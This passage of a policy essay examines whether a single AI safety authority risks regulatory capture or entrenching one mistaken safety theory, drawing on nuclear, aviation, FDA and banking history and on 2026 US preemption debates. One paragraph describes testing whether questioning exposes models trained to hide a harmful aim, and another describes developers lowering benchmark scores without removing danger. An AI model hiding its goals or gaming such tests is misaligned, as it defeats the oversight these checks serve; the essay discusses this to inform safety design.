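| Media capture | 7 | Influencing what the press reports |

Donations and gifts came up less often, and four experts called them important at the time. Experts disagreed about the "revolving door" of staff moving between government and industry. Some thought it was a minor issue, while others expected it to grow once there were rules to interpret, because a company's survival might depend on how an agency read one line. Two of them independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official. After co-founding the AI company Mistral, he lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements.

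Most interviewees did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The majority worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, the danger Stigler emphasised, and one of them thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. Nobody suggested that companies were trying to influence the structure of regulatory institutions. That last finding may be the most out of date, since Anthropic has now drafted a bill that would create a new system of evaluators.

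The counts reflect expert opinion from early 2024. The interviewer showed the experts a list of channels and asked which were most relevant, so the counts measure how many experts considered a channel important, not how much it changed policy. The interviews also produced 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. With so little agreement on what the public interest is, a researcher would struggle with even the first step of Carpenter and Moss's test.

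### Fukushima and the 737 MAX

Official inquiries into a nuclear disaster and an airliner disaster had much better evidence. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. In July 2012 an independent commission set up by the Diet, Japan's parliament, called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO). It described their relationship as a typical example of regulatory capture.

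The commission found that since 2006 the regulators and TEPCO had known that a tsunami as high as the site could knock out all its power. The regulators knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this, but they did not make it prepare. Earlier, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission had told power companies that they need not plan for a long blackout, and then asked the companies to write the justification. New rules could have interrupted TEPCO's operations and weakened its position in lawsuits, and it fought them through the industry's federation.

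This comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard, because the commission documented a motive, a campaign and a safety measure that regulators failed to require. It also shows how the way public bodies are organised can help an industry. The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. The US Atomic Energy Commission had once combined regulation and promotion too. A separate body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, was meant to double-check the agency's work, but it gave way to the same companies. Japan replaced both in September 2012 with one regulator outside the economy ministry.

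The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a different weakness. It certified the Boeing 737 MAX after delegating much of the checking to Boeing employees, who acted on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. Congress had authorised this kind of delegation and encouraged the FAA to use it more. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading led an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

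In its final report on the crashes, published in September 2020, the transport committee of the House of Representatives blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. According to the report, FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees who did the FAA's work reported perceiving undue pressure. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator. He called the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA.

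That last finding is evidence that concealment left the regulator working with false information. In 2021 Boeing admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The decisions to overrule FAA experts are better evidence of capture. However, a committee appointed by the transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its procedures, and supported continued delegation. Congress nevertheless tightened the rules at the end of that year.

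An AI authority would have a strong reason to delegate too, because many of the people best able to test a frontier model work for the company that built it. Delegation would also make one regulator less different from many, because an authority with sole legal power to approve models could still depend on several companies' employees for its judgement.

### Is one body easier to capture?

Cihon and colleagues argue that a central international body could be easier to capture because it gives lobbyists a single target, which lowers their costs. They cite undue corporate influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic as evidence that no institution is fully immune. When one body handles many issues, success is also worth more to a lobbyist, and any failure is likely to be more severe.

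But they also give the opposing argument, that a system of many parallel institutions favours powerful actors, who can afford to send people to every forum when smaller parties cannot. A large developer could staff an office in each of ten capitals, while a small charity might manage one. Centralising decisions could therefore help the public's advocates as much as the industry's lobbyists.

Adding regulators can make capture harder or easier, depending also on how their decisions combine. Suppose a company has a 30% chance of capturing any one regulator, and that its attempts are independent. If a model needs approval from all three of a country's regulators, the company has a 2.7% chance of capturing all three. If approval from any one is enough, it has a 65.7% chance of capturing at least one. The 30% is only an illustration, and the attempts won't be independent if the company uses the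 same experts, arguments and job offers with each regulator, because they will then tend to succeed or fail together.

By contrast, when all three regulators must approve a model, a company that wants to keep a competitor's model off the market only has to capture one of them. Requiring several approvals therefore protects the public better against reckless approval than against regulators who shield incumbents from competition.

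Figures quoted by Wei and colleagues give little sign that dispersed authority limits industry's access to officials. In 2023 industry employed 85% of the lobbyists working on AI-related issues in Washington, where many agencies and committees share responsibility. In Brussels, where power is more concentrated, 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI that year were with industry. The two figures count different things, and both measure access to officials, not influence over them.

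*Both eyes open* argues for many private regulators with overlapping duties, which it considers more likely to avoid capture than a public regulator. Its formal model does not include capture, so this is an argument rather than a result. Private regulators that compete for clients also have a reason to be lenient. For this reason, Ball (2025), who favours competing private bodies under government supervision, includes safeguards against a "race to the bottom" in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

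The case against a single body is stronger when we consider the damage capture does. Cihon and colleagues describe central institutions as brittle, because the features that make them stable can also stop them from adapting. The International Labour Organisation, for example, struggled greatly to reform its rule-making in the 1990s. An ineffective central body can block better efforts, whereas a decentralised system fails to the same extent only if all its parts fail at once. Cihon and colleagues think brittleness depends far more on an institution's design than on centralisation itself. Still, a system with several regulators has a protection that a sole authority lacks, because if interests capture one regulator, the others can expose it or keep working.

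### The accusations of 2026

Critics accuse AI companies of wanting rules that would protect them from competitors. The accusation often concerns proposals for a "FINRA for AI", named after the industry-funded body that oversees US stockbrokers. WLF (2026), a free-market legal group, quotes a supporter who lists the proposal's main features as compulsory membership, industry funding and a supervising agency with a veto. WLF opposes the idea, mainly because it considers FINRA itself unconstitutional.

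One version, proposed in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, would bind all frontier developers and so give them a reason to help write the rules. Foreign AI companies would have to comply but would have no votes or board seats, so leading US developers could write the rules for their foreign rivals. This creates an opportunity for capture, but the proposal does not show that any laboratory intends to exploit it. As protections, a public supervisor would oversee the body, and the proposal's author wants the membership threshold to include start-ups that develop new models.

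The second accusation is that the government defers to the laboratories. After Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said that the administration had "resisted meaningful safeguards" and that nobody knew what authority the new role would carry (quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*). The force's outside advisers include the venture capitalist David Sacks, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Білий дім створив робочу групу для вивчення ризиків та можливостей ШІ*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Sacks was Trump's first AI czar, and his advisory role gives an investor access to the people writing the government's AI policy, though the role alone does not show how he has used that access.

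Novak goes further and claims that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic worked with Trump to get the best regulatory treatment, which in his view meant no regulation. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) points to technology companies' donations to the president's ballroom and says they still need him for government contracts. If that is right, the president also has influence over the companies, because he awards the contracts. Both pieces are opinionated commentary, and neither traces a particular policy to a particular favour.

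Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) provide the most systematic evidence in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They identified 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles about the negotiation of the EU's AI Act and three global AI summits between 2023 and 2025. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and the evasion or contentious interpretation of existing laws. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most frequent justifications. But the researchers say they did not try to measure how far capture occurs. An article can report a company's claim about innovation without showing that any official believed it.

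Trump also publicly defends light regulation by arguing that strict oversight could weaken the United States in its competition with China, as Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues said companies have promoted the same argument for years, so he may have got it from them. He may equally have reached it himself, in which case the policy is lawful political direction that happens to suit the industry. No published evidence settles which it was.

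Accusations of capture can be a form of lobbying. A page on the forum LessWrong uses the term *reverse regulatory capture* for the tactic of warning about capture to defeat regulation. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies whose warnings about capture serve their own interests. A developer that wants no authority gains from persuading people that any authority would end up working for its competitors.

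## Why might it shut out rival approaches to safety?

An authority that no interest group has captured could still shut out people who disagree with it. Experts disagree about what makes AI dangerous and how to prevent harm. Some want to train models to behave well, some want to read a model's inner workings, and others would assume the model is untrustworthy and contain it. Supporters of an approach that one company rejects can try another company, but they may have nowhere else to go if a sole authority rejects it, even if the authority only meant to limit spending or protect secrets.

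### Six routes to exclusion

An authority may be able to shut out rival approaches most effectively by controlling access to models and computing power. Researchers need access to a frontier model to test a safety method on it, and they usually need its weights, which the authority would guard closely, to study its inner workings. The authority would also have to ration computing power, because chips running one experiment cannot run another, so it could turn researchers away without any ill intent.

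This happens inside companies too. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He continued the work at Anthropic, an option he would not have had under a single project.

Licences can have a similar effect. A regulator can require a result, such as a low rate of dangerous answers, or a particular test. Inspectors can check a required test more easily, but a developer with a better test must still run the official one and has little reason to pay for both. In May 2026 US officials were considering a rule that some frontier models would need government clearance before release, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The president's economic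 adviser Kevin Hassett compared the idea to reviews by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A clearance rule would exclude rival methods only if it also prescribed how developers had to demonstrate safety.

A single funder can end a line of research without finding anything wrong with it. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the US government, said in the laboratory's 1995 interview *A visit with Alvin Weinberg* that scientists ask whether a finding is valid, while administrators have to decide which of two valid projects is more valuable. A project that one funder values little may appeal to another, but if there is only one funder, its judgement about value has the same effect as a finding that the method does not work.

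Besides hiding mistakes from outsiders, classification can hold back the technology itself. In 1953 American companies told Congress that they could make progress on nuclear power only if the government relaxed its secrecy rules, and the next year Congress ended the government's monopoly on technical data. Officials usually classify information to keep it from enemies, but outsiders cannot tell when officials have another reason.

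Pre-emption, in which a higher authority's law overrides a lower one's, removes other regulators' rules. Its supporters may only want to spare companies from contradictory demands. But it also prevents anyone from comparing how well different rules work, because the overridden rules never take effect.

Finally, the authority could shut out rival approaches by losing its dissenters. A director might dismiss them, but perhaps more often they leave because they keep losing arguments. The remaining staff then agree with each other more than before, even if no one intended it.

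### When exclusion is justified

A safety authority has to reject some methods to be useful. Suppose a developer offers to prove that its model is safe by asking the model about its intentions. Testers could train several models to pursue a harmful aim and hide it, then see whether the questions expose them. If the questions fail, the authority should reject the answers as evidence. It may also have to forbid experiments that could themselves cause a catastrophe.

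Refusing to rely on a method is a much smaller step than stopping people from studying it. An authority that rejects an approach on the evidence can say what standard the approach failed, and it holds its own preferred methods to the same standard. The approach's supporters can still study it on a safe scale, publish their results and appeal to someone independent of those who made the decision. If the authority blocks all of this, it is suppressing the approach, whatever its motives.

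These freedoms have to exist in practice. Permission to study a method is of little use to a researcher who cannot get a model to study it on. Where publication would help an attacker, a panel of outsiders with security clearance could hear the case instead. The test covers only how an authority rejects an idea, so an authority can fail it by suppressing a bad idea or pass it after rejecting a good one through a fair procedure.

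### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) used several of these routes. Congress created it in 1946 to run a virtual government monopoly on nuclear technology. From 1954 it had three jobs: making weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, written for the agency that later took over regulation, Walker and Wellock (2010) judge that these jobs proved incompatible in a single body.

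In an early case from 1956, a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, an advanced type of reactor, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts reported that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. Before the AEC decided, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The AEC refused to give the panel's report to the governor of Michigan, and offered it to its oversight committee in Congress only if the committee kept it confidential. It then voted three to one to allow construction, but required the utilities to settle the safety questions before the reactor could operate.

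Congress responded in 1957 by requiring the AEC to publish the panel's reports and hold public hearings on reactor applications. The committee's staff had also considered splitting the agency but advised against it, mainly because they doubted a purely regulatory body could recruit enough qualified people. An AI regulator would have the same trouble recruiting.

The larger dispute concerned emergency cooling. If a reactor loses its cooling water, the fuel goes on producing heat and can melt. Until the mid-1960s the AEC relied on the containment building to hold in the radioactivity if that happened. Then companies began ordering much bigger reactors, and in 1967 an AEC task force concluded that molten fuel might break through the containment. Safety now depended on the emergency system for flooding the core with water, and nobody had tested that system on a realistic scale. Meanwhile, the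 AEC was moving money from safety research on existing reactors to the fast breeder, despite complaints from its advisers and regulatory staff.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure blocked the water, and about 90% of it ran out through the break that had caused the leak. The AEC's calculations had not predicted this. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the tests did not show that real systems would fail.

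According to Walker and Wellock, the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and, for a time, even from its oversight committee. Utilities were pressing for faster licences, and the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder. In June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules for emergency cooling, hoping to settle the matter quietly. The same month it cancelled funding for experiments at Oak Ridge in which fuel rods had swollen and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the peak the new rules allowed. The laboratory's head of nuclear safety research, William Cottrell, wrote back: "We are astounded at your decision to discontinue this experimental work."

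His protest appears in *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a 1970s account posted online in 2019. It describes how a small group called the Union of Concerned Scientists challenged the AEC. Three of the group's members visited Oak Ridge in November 1971 and were surprised to find that the AEC's own experts largely shared their doubts. Two of the AEC's licensing specialists, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had warned in an internal memo that June that the calculations were not a sound enough basis for licensing.

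These disagreements were aired at public hearings that began in January 1972, took up 135 days over a year and a half, and filled more than 22,000 pages. The hearings led to a final rule with what Walker and Wellock call small but important revisions. By the test above, the AEC had suppressed the doubts in 1971, when it withheld one set of results and stopped another set of experiments. The hearings then gave the doubters something like an appeal, although the AEC, which had written the rules, also decided the outcome.

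Accounts of the AEC's motives differ. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* accuses it of "irresponsible neglect" and says that every reactor in operation or awaiting a licence could meet the interim rules. Walker and Wellock say the rules would have forced some plants to run at lower power. In their account, the regulators took the Idaho results seriously and expected to resolve the technical questions soon, but the agency worried too much about delay. The regulators were also overwhelmed, as their caseload grew by about 600% between 1965 and 1970 while their numbers grew by about 50%. Walker and Wellock were writing for the AEC's successor, and the other account sides with the AEC's opponents, but both agree that the AEC acted hastily and gave safety research too little priority.

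Weinberg lost his job during the same dispute. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Alvin M. Weinberg* (2008), Union Carbide, which ran Oak Ridge for the AEC, told him in 1972 that he was being fired, and he formally resigned in December 1973 after a year's leave. The tribute says his views on nuclear energy, especially his growing worries about reactor safety, had put him at odds with the AEC. Physics Today's obituary, *Alvin Martin Weinberg*, says outright that he lost his job because of those worries.

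In the 1995 interview, Weinberg names two men who wanted him out. Milton Shaw was determined to build the AEC's chosen breeder, which was cooled by liquid metal, while Weinberg preferred a molten-salt design, partly because he thought it safer. The congressman Chet Holifield was furious about a plan to turn Oak Ridge into a national environmental laboratory. Weinberg adds that after 26 years he left at an appropriate time. But in his memoir he recalls Holifield telling him that if he was worried about reactor safety, perhaps he should leave nuclear energy. Safety, the choice of reactor and the dispute over the laboratory's purpose all seem to have contributed to his departure.

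Oak Ridge National Laboratory Review (1992) says that the AEC also slashed funding for his molten-salt reactor because it was set on the liquid-metal breeder. At the end of 1969, the White House ordered budget cuts that reduced the molten-salt programme by two-thirds. The AEC had not shown that molten salt would not work, but it had one budget and preferred the breeder. No other US agency was in a position to take up the design.

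In 1974 Congress split the AEC into a research agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Critics had long compared the old arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse. After the 1973 oil crisis, Nixon also asked for a new agency, hoping to speed up licensing. The new regulator opened in January 1975. Walker and Wellock say it was less likely to let the aim of developing nuclear power override its safety judgements.

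### The coronavirus test of February 2020

A shorter episode shows how exclusion can happen even when everyone wants the same result. On 4 February 2020 the FDA authorised a coronavirus test designed by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The CDC began sending kits to state and local laboratories within days. Many could not get the kit to work because one component gave false signals on samples that contained no virus. The CDC publicly acknowledged the problem on 12 February.

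Hospital and university laboratories often design their own tests, and in normal times the FDA did not require them to get approval first. But once the government had declared an emergency, the FDA expected them to obtain an emergency authorisation. This procedure was meant to bring tests into use quickly, but here it delayed them. On 24 February the association of public health laboratories asked the FDA to let its members use their own tests. Two days later officials allowed laboratories to use the CDC's kit without the faulty component. On 29 February, after 25 days in which most of the country had depended on one design, the FDA let qualified laboratories start using tests they had validated themselves, before it had reviewed them.

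CDC scientists later traced the fault to contamination of one component and a design flaw in another. The inspector general of the US health department concluded in October 2023 that the failure resulted from weak internal controls at the CDC, both in developing the kit and in its wider laboratory quality procedures. The CDC eventually produced a working kit.

Nobody had yet compared the other laboratories' tests with the CDC's, so nobody had rejected them on the evidence. Researchers could still study and publish, but they could not use their tests on patients and had no quick way to appeal. But when the FDA let companies sell antibody tests without authorisation in March, inaccurate ones spread, and it tightened the rules in May. In a 2022 report on the FDA's decisions, the inspector general found that the agency's efforts to make more tests available had often reduced their quality. A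 regulator that had checked several designs in parallel from January might have avoided both mistakes.

### Several methods under one command

A single authority can back several methods, as the Manhattan Project did when it built the first atomic bombs. A uranium bomb needs a high concentration of uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically almost identical to the rest. In May 1942 the leaders of the American programme could not tell which separation method would work, so they recommended pursuing all the leading candidates at once, along with plutonium, a different bomb material.

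General Leslie Groves, who took command that September, built one huge plant at Oak Ridge to separate uranium with magnets and another to push it as a gas through fine barriers. In 1944 he added a third that used differences in temperature. By 1945 the plants were working in sequence. The thermal plant raised the concentration of uranium-235 to nearly 0.9%, the gas plant to about 7% and the magnetic plant to more than 80%. None of the three had been ready in time to do the whole job alone.

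Several conditions made this possible. The project had an enormous budget, and its leaders feared that Germany would get there first, so backing the wrong method seemed worse than paying for several. Each method had its own team and a powerful advocate, such as Ernest Lawrence for the magnets. Above all, anybody could check how much uranium-235 a plant produced, so Groves could tell whether a method worked without having to agree with the theory behind it. The project could also drop methods on the evidence, as it did with gas centrifuges in late 1942 after mechanical trouble. Engineers returned to them after the war, and centrifuges eventually became the standard way to enrich uranium.

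The thermal method survived partly because Groves did not control it. The physicist Philip Abelson had developed it for the US Navy, outside the Army's project, and the Navy kept paying for it after Groves and his advisers showed little interest. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, did not learn how far Abelson had got until 1944, and then recommended the method to Groves. So even this example of variety under one command depended partly on a second funder, and secrecy between the Army and the Navy delayed them in finding out that they could help each other.

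The project was also much more open to argument about how to build a bomb than about whether to use it. In July 1945 about 70 of its scientists signed a petition urging restraint. The petition did not reach President Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Army kept it classified for years. Weinberg was among those who wanted to demonstrate the bomb rather than drop it on a populated area, though he later changed his mind.

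An AI authority could copy the Manhattan Project's budget and separate teams, but safety has no agreed measure of progress comparable to the amount of uranium-235 produced. A method that seems to work on today's models may also fail on more capable ones. To keep rival approaches going, the authority's leaders would have to fund work they thought mistaken, without a measurement that could settle the disagreement. If money ran short, they would probably cut that work first, as happened with molten salt reactors.

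### One rule for AI, or fifty?

The United States is now arguing about whether federal policy should pre-empt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump tried to restrain the states without Congress. He signed an order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" laws from part of a federal broadband fund.

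The Justice Department created its AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026, but the task force has to win in court to cancel a state's law. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts this approach with airline deregulation, in which Congress itself forbade states to regulate fares and routes. In March the White House asked Congress for legislation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026), the plan would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI, but would let them protect children and enforce general laws against fraud.

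The main test came in Colorado, where a 2024 law required developers and users of AI systems to guard against unlawful discrimination in decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case about two weeks later, as National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) describes. Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled, though the timing does not prove that the lawsuit caused the change. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says the new version drops important safety and testing requirements.

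As of early December 2026, no federal statute broadly overrides state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists an executive order, a framework and a proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission as the main attempts so far to override them. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, originally would have barred states from placing new duties on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. On 19 November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, published an outline that would preserve state laws that protect people more than the bill does. Democrats will soon control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think states may still move faster than Congress.

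At a debate reported by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued for a single national rule because states may define AI products differently. He added that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the data they could use to do it. Small companies would be least able to afford the cost of such conflicts. His association estimates that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure depends on the association's assumptions, and that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from the faster spread of AI. A stronger argument, which doesn't rely on such an estimate, is that a developer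 trains a frontier model once for the whole country, so one state's rules on training could bind people in every other state, who had no vote on them.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, argued at the same debate that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. He wants to require AI companies to publish their safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He criticised a plan to freeze state rules for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI". But he accepted that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, so he and Schruers disagree less about frontier models than about deepfakes or fraud.

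State experiments have taught little about frontier safety so far, because most have addressed other problems. Most AI bills proposed in state legislatures in 2025 dealt with matters such as deepfakes and chatbots that do not disclose that they are AI, according to Brookings Institution research cited in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. That weakens the claim that states are already testing rival ways to prevent a catastrophe, but it does not justify overriding state laws before a federal rule exists, which would end the experiments and put nothing in their place.

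Trahan's proposal would keep a national minimum and let states go further. This works well for a state that wants the same audits more often, but it is harder to apply when a state wants a different method, such as requiring developers to carry insurance instead of hiring auditors, because somebody would have to decide whether insurance protects people more or less than audits.

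## How could one mistaken theory of safety become official and stay official?

Any authority that decides whether insurance protects people better than audits will sometimes decide wrongly, even if no company pressures it and it doesn't mean to shut out rival ideas. So much about AI safety is unsettled that any theory an authority adopts today could easily be wrong in some important way. The mistake does lasting damage if the authority's own rules then keep people from discovering it.

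### From working assumption to rule

Suppose an authority's experts think a model is dangerous mainly if it can help a novice make a biological weapon. They regard this as a working assumption, but to enforce it the authority needs a test that gives the same result whoever runs it, and a score above which a developer may not release the model. So the experts write 500 questions about laboratory work, and the rule sets the limit at 60% correct. They record their doubts about the assumption in an annex rather than in the rule itself.

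Developers then try to lower the score, because their licences depend on it. They might train the model to refuse such questions, or leave the relevant research out of its training data. Either step could make the model safer, but it could also lower the score without removing the danger if the model still helps a user who breaks the task into harmless-looking parts. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

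Meanwhile, the authority trains inspectors to run the test, universities teach it, and consultants sell advice on passing it. After a few years, most people who work in AI safety have built their careers around this test, and replacing it would make much of their expertise worthless. Ministers and journalists, who have never read the annex, assume that a model that passes is safe.

By then, hardly anyone is looking for evidence against the theory. A developer gains nothing by testing for dangers that the rule leaves out, and could lose a lot by finding one. The authority has thousands of scores on its own test and little information about anything else. It may also misread the absence of disasters. If nobody has used a released model to make a weapon, the test may be working, or perhaps nobody has tried.

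Nobody in this example acts in bad faith. The authority could break the sequence at several points, for instance by paying outsiders to look for dangers the test misses. Without such efforts, the mistake lasts until somebody produces contrary evidence for another reason.

### Can researchers share too much?

Philosophers have used simple models to study how a group of honest researchers can settle on the worse of two theories. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) starts with four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that might be better or worse. Their estimates of the probability that the new treatment is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only the last two try the new one.

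Suppose the new treatment is better, but both trials go slightly badly. Each such result would turn up 40% of the time if the new treatment were better and 60% if it were worse. By Bayes' rule, each bad result multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. The most optimistic researcher started with odds of 0.66 to 0.34, or about 1.94. After two bad results her odds are 1.94 × 4/9, or about 0.86, which is a probability of 0.46, so she goes back to the old treatment, as does everyone else.

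The group is now stuck, because using the old treatment produces no information about the new one. If the new treatment is better, the chance of this bad luck is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the optimist had seen only her own result, her probability would have fallen to about 0.56, and she would have tried the new treatment again. Her second trial might have corrected the mistake.

Zollman then ran computer simulations of groups that shared results in different ways. In a "cycle", each researcher sees only the results of two neighbours, while in a "complete" network everyone sees all the results. Across 10,000 runs of each, the cycle found the better treatment more often than the complete network at every group size he tried, but it took much longer. In a sparse network like the cycle, a run of bad luck discourages only a few people, and others keep testing the new treatment.

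Researchers can also keep testing an unpopular theory because they are stubborn. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) found that a group can preserve useful disagreement either by limiting information or by starting with extreme beliefs. If it does both, the disagreement never ends and the group fails to settle on the truth.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) showed that sparse networks have an advantage only in a narrow range of conditions. Zollman had given the old treatment a success rate of 0.5 and the new one 0.501, a difference that is very hard to detect. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, raising the new treatment's rate to 0.51 shrank the cycle's advantage to less than two percentage points, and raising it to 0.525 eliminated the advantage. The advantage was also smaller in larger groups.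 With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the cycle found the better treatment 100% of the time and the complete network 99.12%, but the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average and the complete network took 20.

Limiting communication therefore helps only when few researchers, with little data, are comparing theories of nearly equal merit. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better solutions than hiding good data, such as including people who keep exploring the less popular theory or demanding more evidence before rejecting a theory. They also warn that nobody knows which real communities resemble the model.

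The best-known historical example of harm from too much communication has weakened too. For decades doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed in the 1980s that a bacterium causes most of them. Zollman and others attributed the long delay to a 1954 study by gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer, who examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomachs because he used an unsuitable stain. For *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021), Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann searched the medical literature from the decade before Palmer's paper and concluded that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial theory. Earlier scientists had picked the wrong microbes, and others could not replicate their results. Meanwhile, reducing acid and cutting the nerve that controls it seemed to help patients. Radomski and colleagues suspect that other real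 examples may be hard to find.

The ulcer case still shows how a partly effective treatment leaves people with less reason to look for the real cause. Similarly, if an official safety method stops most of the minor misbehaviour that users see, officials may stop asking whether it also prevents the rare, serious kind.

Frontier safety research shares some of the conditions in which Zollman's effect appears. Few people have access to the most capable models, and there is almost no data on catastrophic failures. But researchers in Zollman's network drop a theory only when they stop believing in it, whereas a safety authority's licensing rule can make even a stubborn dissenter use the official method.

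Reviewers can also mislead each other when they share their conclusions but not their evidence. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) describes a bag that contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns to draw three marbles in private and then announce which colour they think is more common. If you draw two blue marbles and one red but the three people before you all announced red, the sensible answer is red. The first person must have drawn at least two reds, which already cancels out your evidence. Everyone after you reasons the same way, so the announcements can agree even if most of the marbles drawn were blue. Inspectors who see earlier verdicts on a model but not the test results behind them could likewise agree on a verdict that most of the results contradict. Publishing the results would fix this.

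Zollman also reports that experiments with human subjects broadly support the idea that variety helps when problems are hard. But people tend to explore too little, because each person who explores an unpromising option bears the burden while the whole group benefits. This is an argument for giving a central body money for unpopular research, provided it is willing to spend it that way.

### Banks that measured risk the same way

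Bank regulators, for example, spread one method of measuring risk. A bank must fund part of its assets with capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international standards for how much capital banks need. From 1996, it let banks use "value-at-risk" models to calculate the capital they needed for their trading (Bank of Canada, *Procyclicality and Value at Risk*, 2012). If a bank's daily value at risk is $1 million at the 99% level, it expects to lose more than that on only one day in a hundred.

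In 2001 the committee proposed a new accord, Basel II, which would extend the use of banks' own models and rely more on credit ratings. *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001) objected that the models treated risk like the weather, which forecasts do not change. Markets, however, react to what banks do. If many banks use similar models, a fall in prices leads them all to sell at once, which pushes prices down further and raises the models' estimates of risk. In simulations the paper cites, value-at-risk rules could cause crashes that would not otherwise have happened, because the rules stopped bolder investors from buying when others had to sell.

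Daníelsson and colleagues also pointed out that value at risk does not measure losses beyond its cut-off. If value at risk is $1 million, the worst possible loss might be $1.1 million or $100 million. They doubted that credit ratings were reliable, and warned that even publishing more information could make banks behave more alike. The seven signatories, who included Goodhart of Goodhart's law, wrote, "Reconsider before it is too late." The committee adopted Basel II in 2004 with internal models and credit ratings still central.

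Capital rules also steered banks towards the same assets. Under a US rule in force from 2002, a bank normally needed at least $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home loans it kept. It needed only $1.60 if it instead held $100 of securities made from such loans and a rating agency had graded them AAA or AA. Banks bought huge amounts of these securities. When American house prices fell, many of the ratings proved badly wrong, and banks that had each looked safe lost money on similar assets at the same time.

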